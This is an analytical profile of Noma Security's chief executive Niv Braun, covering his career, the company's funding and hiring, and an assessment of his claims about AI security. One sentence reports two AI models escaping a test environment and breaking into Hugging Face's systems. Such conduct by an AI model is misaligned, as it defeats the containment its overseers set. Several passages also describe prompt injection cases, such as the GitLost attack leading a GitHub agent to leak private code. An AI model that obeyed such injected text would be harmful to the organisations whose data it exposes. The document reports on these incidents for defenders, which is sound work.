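# Niv Braun: career from Israeli military intelligence to Noma Security

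## Military service, Verint and the founding of Noma

Niv Braun is the chief executive of Noma Security, which sells software for protecting AI systems inside large organisations. He founded the company in 2023 with Alon Tron, its chief technology officer, and it operates from Tel Aviv and New York. Before founding Noma, Braun served in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence and cyber unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and then headed a business unit at the software company Verint. Little public information is available about those earlier years, and most of it comes from Noma, its investors or short conference speaker biographies.

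Noma calls its product an "enterprise AI and agent security platform" in a 2026 press release, *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant*. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools and takes actions for a user or an organisation. It may answer mail, query a customer database or change code, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. The company profile in CTech's *Noma*, a September 2026 interview with the head of Noma's research team, lists four parts of the platform. "AI security posture management" keeps an inventory of the AI a customer uses and checks its setup for weaknesses. "AI red teaming" runs simulated attacks to find out which ones work. "AI detection and response" monitors AI systems while they run, and access control limits what they can reach.

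The terms "AI supply chain" and "prompt injection" also come up whenever Braun speaks about this work. The AI supply chain is the data, models, code and tools, often from outside parties, that developers use to build an AI system. An attacker who tampers with one of them can reach everyone who builds on it. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. An agent that handles incoming messages can pick up this text from one of them, so the attacker does not have to type it into a chat window. In *AI Observability*, an interview with Braun, Vishwa Pandagle described how a single message can set off actions in a system without any input from the user.

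### Unit 8200 and its veterans

Unit 8200 intercepts communications, breaks codes and carries out cyber operations for Israeli military intelligence. Most Israeli soldiers enter the army as conscripts at about eighteen, and the unit has an early pick of those with a gift for computing, mathematics or languages. These recruits may spend several years working on live networks and leave in their early twenties with experience that few civilians their age can match. They also leave with a network of former colleagues who make natural co-founders and first employees. Gil Shwed, who co-founded the firewall company Check Point in 1993, is the best-known early example of a veteran who started a company, and many others have followed.

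The industry's efforts to recruit intelligence soldiers have annoyed the army. In December 2019, O'Reilly's *Unit 8200* recounts, the security company SentinelOne put up an English-language recruiting billboard opposite the entrance to the intelligence base at Glilot, north of Tel Aviv. The unit's commander wrote to his soldiers that the advertisement was "cynical and reckless". Glilot Capital Partners, the venture firm that led Noma's first funding round, also has Glilot in its name.

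The unit's name also works as a credential for a founder, though outsiders can seldom check what a veteran did there. Kobi Samboursky (2024), in *One Platform to Solve all Current & Future AI Security Risks*, counted the founders' time in the "prestigious 8200 intelligence unit" among the causes of Noma's rapid growth. As the founder of Glilot Capital Partners, he had money in Noma when he wrote this. His post is good evidence of how an investor values the unit but rather weak evidence of what Braun did in it.

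### The biography

The fullest account of Braun's career before Noma is one paragraph in *Niv Braun*, his speaker page at the SANS Institute, an American organisation that trains security professionals. It describes him as "a security manager in Unit 8200" who worked there with experts on security and AI. He then "went on to lead the security products business unit at Verint". The paragraph also covers Noma and his part in AI security standards.

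The trade outlet SC Media has run the same paragraph at least twice, once with *The Journey From Unit 8200 To The Cybersecurity Startup World*, an episode of its video series Founder Stories, and once with a discussion of software security on its site. Noma sponsored both segments. The three printings count as one source, and the text probably came from Braun or his company, as speaker biographies usually do.

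All three copies of the paragraph describe Noma as "a stealth cybersecurity startup", meaning one that has not yet announced itself publicly. But Samboursky's post of 4 November 2024 put Noma's exit from stealth a few days earlier. The first Founder Stories episodes came out on 5 November, according to Jessica Vose's *Exploring the First Few Episodes of CyberRisk Alliance's Founder Stories* (2024), and Braun's was the eighth. So when SC Media published the paragraph beside his interview, it was already out of date on the one point that any reader could have checked. This is a small sign that nobody, including SC Media, revised the text along the way, though the rest may still be correct.

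The paragraph leaves out most of what a reader would want from a career history, including his military rank and the dates of his army service and his time at Verint. It also doesn't describe his duties as "security manager", a title that could cover a wide range of work. Secrecy may well explain the gaps about his military service, but hardly those about Verint. Both jobs are in management, and neither this biography nor the news coverage of Noma mentions a post as a software engineer or a data engineer.

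One interview could mislead on that last point. On a podcast for data scientists and data engineers, Metacast's *Niv Braun on AI Security Measures and Emerging Threats* (2025), Braun repeatedly said "we" when he meant data teams, as in "We're not security experts. We don't want to be security experts". He was probably speaking from his audience's point of view, since a literal reading would contradict everything else he has published about himself, and a few minutes later he used "we" for the security industry. He also said that data practitioners had built the company, but he was describing his team, and the remark isn't evidence that he had held such a job himself.

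Braun discusses why he chose cybersecurity after Unit 8200 in the Founder Stories episode, from 1:03 to 2:25. SC Media's page for the episode has a summary and a timed list of topics but no transcript, and the summary mentions his "motivations for entering cybersecurity" without stating them.

### Verint and Cognyte

For most of its history, Verint had two businesses. One sold call recording and other customer-service software to companies, and the other sold security and intelligence products to buyers that included police forces and intelligence agencies. According to its leadership page, Verint was founded in 1994, went public in 2002 and had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2015.

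Verint split in two on 1 February 2021. Its cyber and security business became an independent company called Cognyte Software. Celia Fleischaker, Verint's chief marketing officer, wrote that what remained of Verint "relates only to customer engagement software", in a reply on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks the conduct of companies. Cognyte, which describes itself as a maker of "investigative analytics software", has kept close ties to the Israeli security services. In January 2025 it appointed Nadav Argaman, a former director of the Israel Security Agency, as a senior adviser.

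The dates of Braun's job are missing, so it is unclear where it fits into this. If he ran the security products unit before February 2021, it most likely belonged to the half that became Cognyte. A later date would be harder to reconcile with Fleischaker's letter, since by her account Verint no longer had a security business. In that case, the unit might have protected customer-service software, or the biography might use the old parent company's name for a job at Cognyte. The paragraph gives no evidence for one of these possibilities over another.

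According to the biography, Braun experienced "first-hand the undeniable opportunities and unique security challenges of AI" at Verint. Knowing when he worked there would also help to interpret this phrase. Before 2021, it would have meant mostly conventional machine learning, such as models that classify speech, images or transactions, because large language models had not yet reached ordinary businesses. After 2022, it could have meant chatbots. The paragraph names no product or incident, so the phrase is weak evidence of expertise in either.

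### Tron and the founding of Noma

CTech's *AI security platform Noma raises $25 million Series A* and *Noma Security raises $100 million to defend against AI agent vulnerabilities* both report that Braun and his co-founder met in Unit 8200 and founded the company in 2023. CTech is the English-language technology site of the Israeli business daily Calcalist. *AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m*, in the rival daily Globes, also describes both men as graduates of the unit and gives the same founding year. These reports accompanied company announcements and very likely repeat what Noma told reporters, so their agreement adds little support. Still, anyone can check the founding year in a company register, and no other year has been reported.

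It is less clear how the two men divided the work before Noma, because neither Jewish Business News nor Samboursky says explicitly who led what. Jewish Business News' *Noma Launches AI Security Platform to Protect Enterprise Machine Learning Data Pipeline* credits them with "their respective experience leading security groups and data science teams". The word "respective", with Braun named first, implies that he led security groups and Tron led data science teams. That would fit Braun's title of security manager and Tron's role as head of technology. Samboursky made nearly the same statement but placed the leadership of both kinds of team inside Unit 8200, whereas the Jewish Business News sentence could also include civilian jobs.

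When Noma came out of stealth, Braun told the technology news site VentureBeat (2024) that he and Tron "served together in the military" and that both saw a gap in the security tools available for data science and AI work. He said data scientists, data engineers and analysts had "nothing similar" to the tools that helped software engineers work securely, and were "left unprotected".

On the podcast, Braun gave data scientists' notebooks as an example of the gap. Companies routinely run automated scans of their software developers' code. Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, which are interactive documents that mix code, results and commentary. Braun said nobody scans these, although they are often connected to more sensitive data than developers' tools are. Noma set out to give data teams the protection that developers already had, across what it calls the Data and AI lifecycle,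 the whole process from collecting data and training a model to running it in production. Braun did not mention AI agents, which are now the most prominent part of the company's marketing, when he told VentureBeat how Noma was founded.

The VentureBeat story and the biography differ a little on where the idea came from. Braun told VentureBeat about the army and did not mention Verint, while in the biography he encounters the security problems of AI at Verint. The accounts can both be true, since Braun may have noticed the problem in the army and seen it again at Verint, and founders tend to shorten such histories for reporters. But the VentureBeat version also explains why there were two founders, since Tron shared the military service and no account places him at Verint.

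### The standards work

Noma also claims a part in writing the rules of its field. The claim has two halves, which concern different bodies.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. It is best known for its lists of the ten most serious risks in a given area. The OWASP AI Exchange is a shared guide to threats against AI systems and the defences against them. Braun recommended it on the podcast as "very comprehensive" because it covers conventional machine learning and data pipelines as well as large language models, and because both security staff and data scientists can use it. SANS Institute's page calls him "a core member" of the Exchange, while the 2024 CTech and Jewish Business News reports say Noma is the member.

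He also said on the podcast that "we" were helping to build an official OWASP framework for listing the AI models in an organisation. The framework is based on the software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program that lets its owner quickly find where a dangerous component is in use. An AI version would record each model, whether the organisation built it, downloaded it or used it through an outside service, and the data used to train it. This is the most specific thing Braun has said about his standards work, but he did not specify what he or Noma contributed.

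The other half of the claim concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that issues technical standards. NIST SP 800-218 sets out practices for developing software securely. SP 800-218A, released in July 2024, extends them to generative AI and other large models, adding practices such as checking the integrity of training data before use. Jewish Business News credits Noma with "informing guidelines like NIST SP 800-218A". VentureBeat wrote more specifically that Noma took part in developing the guidelines through its involvement with the AI Exchange. If so, Noma contributed indirectly, as part of a group.

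The timing is possible, because Noma existed by 2023 and NIST worked on the document in the first half of 2024. NIST published a draft that April and invited public comments, so "informing" could mean anything from a paragraph in a group's letter to months of drafting. The CTech and Jewish Business News reports share whole sentences on the subject, which suggests that both drew on Noma's launch material. None of these accounts cites a page at OWASP or NIST that names Braun or his company, or identifies a passage that either of them wrote. Membership of an open volunteer project is easy to believe on the company's word, but influence on a federal guideline is a larger claim that would need a contributor list or a published comment to support it.

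## Braun as chief executive: funding, growth and offices

Braun's years at Noma are easier to follow than his earlier career because startups usually announce the money they raise. Noma raised $132 million in three rounds between early 2024 and July 2025. In each round, a startup sells new shares to investors. The lead investor negotiates the terms and usually puts in the most money. A seed round pays for a first product and a small team. A Series A usually follows once some customers have bought the product, and a Series B pays for expansion. Noma is a private company and publishes no accounts, so its growth figures come from the company itself.

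### The seed round and Series A

Glilot Capital Partners led Noma's $7 million seed round, and Cyber Club London also invested. Startupim's *Noma Security*, an entry in a database of Israeli startups, dates the round to January 2024. Noma did not announce it at the time.

The company announced both of its early funding rounds on 31 October 2024, the day it left stealth. Ballistic Ventures, an American firm specialising in cybersecurity, had led the $25 million Series A. Noma (2024) wrote in its launch release that it already had paying customers, including Fortune 500 companies. Samboursky of Glilot recalled a "swift sales approach" that won several large clients before the launch.

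Dozens of individuals also invested. Many were current or former chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's security, from companies such as McDonald's, Google DeepMind and T-Mobile. CTech also listed several founders of Israeli security startups, including Zohar Alon of Dome9 and Ofer Ben-Noon and Ohad Bobrov of Talon. CISOs are useful investors for Noma because they buy products like its own, so they can tell Braun what buyers want and introduce him to other CISOs. But they invested as individuals, which does not show that McDonald's or Google DeepMind invested in Noma or used its software.

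Accounts of the launch describe the $32 million differently. CTech split it into $25 million and $7 million, and SiliconANGLE's *Israeli AI security startup Noma launches with $32M* (2024) also separated the Series A from the seed round. SecurityWeek's *Noma Security Raises $32 Million to Safeguard Gen-AI Applications* called the whole sum a Series A that followed a seed round, which would put the total above $32 million. This mistake was easy to make from Noma's release, which mentioned the Series A right after the $32 million and never stated the size of either round. By June 2025 Noma itself was referring to a "$32M Series A".

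Later totals show that the Series A was $25 million. Scheer (2025), in the Reuters report *Israeli cyber startup Noma Security raises $100 million in private funding round*, put the total raised by July 2025 at $132 million, as did CTech. That is the sum of the $7 million seed, the $25 million Series A and the $100 million round. A $32 million Series A would have brought the total to $139 million.

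Some later accounts also misdate the launch. Noma's release and SiliconANGLE's story are both dated 31 October 2024, but on 4 June 2025 Noma Security (2025) wrote that it had left stealth "in November 2024". The company repeated the error when it announced the Series B, and Globes and Reuters followed it, while CTech kept to October. The June release was evidently edited carelessly, since it also introduced Braun as the chief executive of Vulcan Cyber, a different company.

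### Two smaller investments

Noma gained two more investors in June 2025 but did not disclose how much either invested. On 5 June, Noma Security (2025) announced an investment by Databricks Ventures, the investment arm of the data and AI company Databricks. The two companies also formed a partnership that connects Noma's platform to the systems in which Databricks customers build their AI, giving Braun a way to sell to those customers. Andrew Ferguson, a vice president at Databricks Ventures, said that many of them already used Noma.

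A week later, Noma Security (2025) announced an investment by Silicon Valley CISOs Investments (SVCI), a group of more than 60 CISOs who jointly back young security companies. Noma was the eighteenth security company in SVCI's portfolio. Braun said the group's members were giving Noma guidance and feedback on the product.

Noma treats such backing as proof of its quality, and it deserves some weight because these people buy security software as part of their jobs. But the endorsements overlap. In its 4 June release, Noma announced its place on "Rising in Cyber 2025", a list of 30 promising startups. The venture firm Notable Capital had launched the list, and nearly 150 security executives voted on it. The same release named SVCI among Noma's backers. Eight days later, Al Ghous, a co-founder of SVCI and the CISO of Notable Capital, praised Noma on SVCI's behalf.

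The three main rounds add up to the full $132 million, so the total does not appear to count the June money separately. The June amounts may have been too small to change a rounded total, or Noma may have included them in the Series B.

### The Series B

Noma announced its $100 million Series B on 31 July 2025, nine months after its launch. Evolution Equity Partners, a New York firm with investments in more than sixty cybersecurity companies, led the round, and Ballistic and Glilot invested again. Seals (2025) reprinted the company's announcement in the *Disaster Recovery Journal* as *Noma Security Raises $100M to Drive Adoption of AI Agent Security*. In it, Richard Seewald, Evolution's founder, said the firm invested because Noma had built one platform for all of a CISO's problems with AI and its customer numbers were growing fast. The company planned to spend the money on sales in North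 America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and on its product and research teams in Tel Aviv.

It was a good week for an Israeli security company to raise money. Scheer noted that Palo Alto Networks had agreed the day before to buy CyberArk for $25 billion, and that Alphabet had agreed in March to buy Wiz for $32 billion. Investors could see that large buyers would pay high prices. Startupim's news list for Noma includes a CTech story of 22 July that tipped Noma itself, along with four other AI security startups, as a takeover target.

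In September 2026, CTech still reported that Noma had raised a total of $132 million, and no outlet has reported a later funding round or a sale of the company.

The price of the Series B is less certain than its size. Noma disclosed no valuation, but Globes reported, from unnamed sources, that investors had valued the company at $400 million. The report leaves open whether that figure includes the new money, and the answer changes how much of the company Braun and the other shareholders gave up:

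- If the $400 million includes the new money, the company was worth $300 million before the round. The investors' $100 million then bought 100/400 of it, or 25%.
- If the $400 million is the value before the round, the company was worth $500 million afterwards, and the same $100 million bought 100/500, or 20%.

Evolution's own stake would be smaller in either case, because Ballistic and Glilot supplied part of the $100 million. Braun's remaining stake is not public.

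### Revenue growth

With the Series B, Noma also announced that its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had risen by more than 1,300% in a year, to more than fourteen times its earlier level. Noma has not published the starting figure, so the percentage gives little indication of the company's size. At fourteen times, ARR of $200,000 would have grown to $2.8 million, and ARR of $1 million to $14 million. A valuation of $400 million would be about 143 times ARR in the first case and about 29 times in the second.

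The starting figure was probably low. The year in question began around the middle of 2024, when Noma was still in stealth and relying on its seed funding. A year later, the company had several dozen customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Noma Security closes $100M funding round* (2025). If it had 42 customers who all paid about the same, fourteenfold growth would mean it had started the year with three. That is still fast for a company that sells to large organisations, whose security departments tend to buy slowly. But a startup can grow by such a large percentage only while it is very small, and Noma has published no comparable figure for the following year.

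### Staff and offices

Several outlets have also reported Noma's headcount, a rougher measure of growth. The company had 20 employees at its launch in October 2024 and planned to double that within a year. In July 2025 CTech and Globes both reported 40 employees, which would mean Braun had met the target about three months early. Built In, an American technology jobs site, listed 131 employees in its profile of Noma in mid-2026, and CTech reported about 150 that September.

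Startupim's count of 68 employees does not fit this series. An editor updated the entry on 1 August 2025, one day after the two newspapers printed 40. The newspapers may have taken an old number from Noma's press material, or Startupim may have counted contractors and new hires who had not yet started. If Noma had 40 employees at the Series B, its headcount grew nearly fourfold to reach 150 in September 2026; if it had 68, the headcount a little more than doubled. Either way, more than half of Noma's staff in September 2026 had joined after that round.

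Most of Noma's engineering is in Tel Aviv. CTech described a development centre there and offices in the United States, and in mid-2026 the technical jobs Noma advertised on Built In were also in Tel Aviv. Its Built In advertisement for a solution architect places the office near HaShalom railway station, in the city's main business district, and mentions teams in the Netherlands and London.

Sources differ on where Noma is based. SecurityWeek's 2024 story first calls it a Tel Aviv company, then places its headquarters in "Herzliya, Tel Aviv". Herzliya is a separate city a few miles north of Tel Aviv, so the phrase may refer to an earlier office or be a mistake. Noma issued its launch release and its June 2025 releases from Tel Aviv but announced its Series B from New York, which Built In lists as the company's location.

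Israeli security companies often make this move because their largest customers are American. They put sales and some executives in the United States, give an American city as their address and keep their engineers in Israel. Noma probably did the same around the time of the Series B. Startupim's entry includes an Israeli company registration number, so at least part of the business is legally Israeli, but the number doesn't show whether the parent company is Israeli or American. Noma probably builds its product in Tel Aviv, and it now seems to present itself as a New York business.

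### The executives Braun hired

Braun began to fill senior posts soon after the Series B. Digital IT News' *Noma Security Adds Proven Leaders to Executive Team* reported the first two appointments. Diana Kelley became chief information security officer, the same job she had held at Protect AI, another AI security company. She had earlier held senior posts at Microsoft, IBM and Symantec. Mavi Grizer came from Wiz to run customer success, which helps customers use the product so that they renew their subscriptions. Braun described both posts as "customer-facing", since Kelley was also to advise customers, in addition to a security chief's usual work of protecting the company's own systems.

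Ralph Pisani followed as chief revenue officer, in charge of all sales. He too came from Protect AI, and before that he was president of the security company Exabeam, according to CIO Influence's *Noma Security Appoints Ralph Pisani as Chief Revenue Officer*. In February 2026 Noma hired another Exabeam veteran, Ted Plumis, to manage its "channel", the resellers, consultancies and outside security providers that sell its products. According to TechIntelPro's *Noma Security Names Ted Plumis VP of Global Channels* (2026), he helped Exabeam grow from no revenue to more than $200 million in ARR. Braun said Plumis would speed up a "channel-driven growth strategy".

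All four jobs involve winning, advising or keeping customers, which is typical of a company that has a product people will buy and wants to sell much more of it. A founder with a small team can handle a few dozen accounts, but selling through partners on several continents takes managers who have done it before, and Braun hired people who had. Public announcements may slightly exaggerate the pattern, because companies announce appointments that customers might notice and seldom announce a new head of engineering. Tron has remained in charge of technology throughout.

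Noma built up its internal departments more slowly. Noa Kremer was its vice president for personnel by September 2025, when she wrote a book review that appears on CTech's *Noma Security* page. But in June 2026 the company was still looking for someone to build its finance function "from scratch", according to an advertisement on Built In NYC's *Noma Security* page. That was rather late for a company with about 130 employees and $132 million raised, and Noma had presumably relied on outside accountants until then. The new hire would work closely with Braun on budgets, accounts, pricing and "fundraising preparation", which could point to another round but is a routine part of such a job. A separate advertisement, on Built In Austin's *Noma Security* page, was for a global head of recruiting who would work with the chief executive and a chief financial officer, so Noma either had filled the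 top finance post by then or expected to.

In his Founder Stories interview, Braun discussed his approach to funding for about three minutes, then the timing of hires and lessons from early hiring for more than four. SC Media called his funding approach "unique" and said he stressed timing in hiring sales teams, but it did not report his advice on either subject.

Braun signed up large customers while Noma was in stealth, had dozens of them by the Series B, and appointed a head of sales, Pisani, only after that. This fits common startup advice that founders should sell the product themselves until they understand why customers buy it. However, Pisani may have taken over an existing sales team, and Noma has not said when it hired its first salesperson.

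## Braun's argument about AI security and how it holds up

In 2024, Braun argued that Noma was needed to protect the work of data scientists, whose lack of security tools he said he had noticed in the army. By mid-2025 he was talking mostly about AI agents. Some of his reasons hold up better than others. His best-known forecast was that AI would have its own SolarWinds or Log4Shell, and there have now been two years of incidents to check it against fairly.

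### The case in 2024

When Noma launched, Braun told SecurityWeek that building an AI model is "truly a different process" from writing conventional software. Data engineers collect data and put it into a consistent format. Data scientists then train a model on it and choose the settings that shape the result.

The code in their notebooks goes unscanned. The data also needs protection, because anyone who can alter it can alter the model. SiliconANGLE gave the example of a virus detector that misses certain viruses because hackers tampered with its training data. A code scanner would not catch this, because the flaw comes from the training data rather than the code.

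Many companies also download finished models, often from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them. Braun argued that older security tools cannot inspect these files. Conventional scanners look for known flaws in source code and familiar software packages, but a model file consists mostly of numbers. In some formats, the file can also contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so a company might unknowingly run a program it would never have agreed to install.

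Braun's last argument was that the finished application creates new risks because its behaviour is statistical. Conventional software responds predictably to a given input, while ChatGPT may answer the same question in three different ways. He said an attacker can craft an input that makes the model release data or do something its developers never intended. He argued for a single product covering the whole Data and AI lifecycle because a company would have weak points at every stage from raw data to daily use, and protecting one stage would leave the others open.

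Most of Braun's argument was sound, but it understated how many AI security tools already existed. Hugging Face was already scanning uploaded files for malicious code in 2024. Protect AI, from which Noma later hired two executives, had released a free scanner for model files in 2023. Braun was describing older tools, and he wasn't wrong about them. He also said that organisations were already being compromised through badly configured data pipelines and malicious models, but he gave no examples.

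### The move to agents

Noma Security launched a product called AI Agent Security on 6 August 2025, six days after announcing its Series B (Noma Security, 2025). It covers agents that office staff assemble without programming, agents that engineers build into applications, and coding assistants. It extends the main platform's inventory, simulated attacks and live monitoring to these agents, and checks their tools for weaknesses.

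The change of emphasis made sense because a misdirected agent can do what an attacker wants. Braun told Pandagle that a chatbot "is manageable", while an agent with access to a company's systems is "a completely different risk surface". In Ynetnews' *As AI agents gain autonomy, new security risks emerge across enterprises*, he said that an attacker who gained control of a customer support agent, for example, might transfer money, copy confidential data and send malicious emails to staff. The article introduced Noma's Agentic Risk Map, which shows the systems an attacker could reach from each agent.

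By September 2026 Noma had reduced its thinking to one claim, given in its CTech profile, that a model's behaviour has replaced code in enforcing the "trust boundary" of an agentic system. A trust boundary is the line between what a system accepts from outsiders and what it does on its own authority. On an ordinary website, code enforces that line. A visitor can type anything into the search box, but the program treats the text only as a search term and checks the visitor's permissions before showing a private record. An agent reads outside text and then chooses its next action, so much of its security depends on whether the model gives that text any authority. According to Noma, nobody can patch this weakness like a bug, and companies have to contain it instead.

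The claim goes a little too far. Code still determines which files an agent can open and where it can send messages, and an agent with no access to payroll records can't leak them, even if someone misleads it. The model's behaviour becomes the boundary only within the permissions a company has granted. Braun's complaint that companies give agents "far more access than they need" supports this narrower version.

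### Varying answers and injected instructions

The weakest part of the 2024 case was its emphasis on how a model's answers vary, because variation does not make a model insecure. A developer can make a language model's answers nearly repeatable by setting it to pick the most probable next word every time, but an attack that works on that model will then work nearly every time.

Variation does make testing harder. If an attack succeeds once in 100 attempts, ten trials would miss it about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and a tester would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This supports Braun's later advice to monitor models continuously, because "You can't audit it once and move on".

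A better explanation for prompt injection is that models do not reliably separate instructions from data. A well-written program sends its commands to a database separately from the text a customer typed, so the database never treats that text as a command. But a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any document it is reading as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the outside text begins and train the model to distrust it, which makes the model less likely to follow the wrong instructions but doesn't remove the risk.

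Braun came close to this explanation in the Pandagle interview. He called prompt injection "social engineering for AI" and said the model follows the attacker's instructions "instead of the developer's". This argument is stronger than the one from 2024 because it would still apply to a model that always gave the same answer.

### GitLost

Noma's best evidence for its thesis is the work of Noma Labs, the research team under Sasi Levi, and not of Braun himself. Many companies store their code on GitHub, which offers AI agents that handle routine work on software projects. In July 2026 Noma Labs published GitLost, which showed that text from an outsider could lead such an agent to expose private material.

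The test was fairly narrow. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the agent had permission to read the organisation's other projects, including private ones, and it published a private project's README, the file that introduces a project. Noma reported the problem to GitHub before making it public. Levi told CTech that researchers already knew outside text could mislead a model. He thought the important point was that the agent had permissions the attacker lacked.

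One success proves that this failure can happen in a real product, even with GitHub's safeguards. It doesn't show how many companies had given their agents such wide access or whether criminals had ever used the weakness, and it didn't test Noma's software. Other researchers have found similar problems, so the weakness is not unique to GitHub. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four teams that broke AI agents in different ways within about ten days that July, also in demonstrations.

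Noma advised developers to give agents only the permissions they need and to restrict what agents can post publicly. Code can enforce both measures, which again supports the narrower version of the trust boundary claim. According to *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from Kiteworks, another security vendor, GitHub updated its documentation afterwards, but Noma maintains that the design flaw remains.

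Braun told Pandagle that "we" had found a flaw in Google Gemini that let an attacker "take over an account". The CTech profile describes GeminiJack, the Gemini flaw that his researchers at Noma Labs found, as a way to leak company data. If Braun meant the same flaw, he overstated what an attacker could do with it.

### One platform or several tools

Braun told SecurityWeek that a security department would otherwise need "four different tools from four different vendors". His argument for combining them is reasonable because one attack can cross several stages of the lifecycle. A tool that only scans model files may find a bad model without detecting that an agent uses it or that the agent can read the customer database. Samboursky, one of Noma's investors, said in VentureBeat that conventional software security had grown over decades into a collection of separate tools, and that buyers now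 wanted them combined.

A vendor that covers everything may do some of it less well than a specialist, and its customers cannot easily replace one weak part. The choice depends on how well the products work, but Braun's evidence was about what customers bought. Noma sold three products at its launch, separately or under one licence, and he said that 95% of customers had taken the full package.

The 95% figure is Noma's own and dates from when it had few customers. With 20 customers, for example, it would mean that 19 took the package. Companies that wanted one specialist tool probably went to another vendor and so weren't counted. Price may also have played a part, since VentureBeat understood from Braun's comments that the full licence was the most cost-effective option. The figure is decent evidence that early customers liked the bundle, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the bundle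 stops.

### The "only" vendor

Braun made a bolder claim with the Series B in July 2025. In a statement that CTech printed, he called Noma "the only cybersecurity vendor to offer an end-to-end platform" built for the risks of AI agents. A week later, in the release for AI Agent Security, he called Noma "the first platform purpose built to secure agents at scale", a claim that, unlike the earlier one, could remain true after rivals appeared.

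Zenity, another Israeli company, is the clearest rival. Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*, reported that it had 230 employees, well above Noma's headcount. Zenity says its software monitors an agent's actions as they happen and can block or change them if the agent departs from its original purpose. This product overlaps heavily with Noma's runtime protection. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, also called his company's approach "unique".

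The August 2026 round shows that investors now see at least two serious companies in this market, but it doesn't establish what Zenity sold a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks is a better test of whether the claim was true at the time. In April 2025 it had announced Prisma AIRS, which combined model scanning, simulated attacks and runtime protection, and it listed agents among the things Prisma AIRS would secure. Braun could answer that the product was for AI in general and not "purpose-built" for agents. Neither that phrase nor "end-to-end" has an agreed meaning, so the claim is hard to disprove and gives buyers little information.

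Larger vendors also want this business. Kramer (2026), who runs the network security company Cato Networks, argued in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity* that agents greatly magnify the danger from insiders and that companies must control how the agents interact with users.

### The SolarWinds and Log4Shell forecast

In October 2024 Braun told SecurityWeek it was "only a matter of time" before AI had its equivalent of SolarWinds or Log4Shell. SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. In 2020 hackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers, hid a back door in Orion's updates. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the hackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

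Log4Shell was an accidental flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Attacks began almost at once after it became public in December 2021, and many organisations did not know which of their systems contained Log4j.

In both cases, a weakness in one shared component harmed many organisations. To count as an AI equivalent, an incident should do the same through a component of the AI supply chain. Exposure alone shouldn't count as harm, since few of the 18,000 SolarWinds customers suffered a deeper break-in. A stricter test would also require the attack to work through the AI itself, for example by poisoning a model or injecting instructions.

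The earliest candidate came in August 2025, two days after Noma launched its agent product. It involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers had stolen Drift's access tokens, the digital keys that connect it to other services, and used them to copy data from businesses' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records.

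Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, although Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". A Google Cloud spokesperson said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) that the stolen data certainly contained victims' secrets. Drift therefore meets the broad test. But nobody reported that the attackers had misled the chatbot, and the same theft would have worked against any sales tool that held the same tokens.

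LiteLLM is a closer match because it is an AI development tool. Developers use this free software to connect their applications to models from many companies. On 24 March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions that stole passwords and access keys and were online for about 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations, but warned that this number described exposure and did not prove that each one had been compromised (SecurityWeek, *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*). Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, did confirm a breach to Nolan and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

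The attackers had reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. Another security firm, SOCRadar, found that the earlier Trivy attack had already affected 95% of the 2,500 organisations, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*. The stolen records began on 19 March, five days before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. If SOCRadar is right, only about 125 of the organisations were first exposed through LiteLLM, and most of the damage started with a conventional security tool.

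Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version in roughly two hours. Within hours, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced the attack to an internal key that someone at LiteLLM had put in a public code repository in May. The company removed the file containing it but did not cancel the key.

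Two other incidents fit Braun's argument less well. Microsoft (2026) found that attackers had probably exploited flaws in an exposed LiteLLM installation, an incident similar to Log4Shell but smaller in scale. Gordon also covered an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. AI was central to that attack, and Hugging Face was the supplier Braun had worried about, but no harm was reported to the many companies that download models from it.

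Braun's forecast met the broad test within about a year and a half, with the March attack on LiteLLM as the best example, but had not met the strict test by late 2026. The forecast was also fairly safe, since he set no deadline and AI tools consist largely of ordinary software, which attackers were already targeting in this way.

These incidents give less support to his conclusion that companies urgently need a new kind of security product. Cancelling an exposed key would have blocked the October attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says customers who ran its official packaged version were safe in March because that version fixes which components it uses. A platform like Noma's could still help a company quickly find where it uses LiteLLM. But Trivy was also a security product, and attackers valued it for its access to other systems. Braun told VentureBeat that Noma would "automatically map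 and scan everything" in a customer's environment, so Noma's software could become a target for the same reason.

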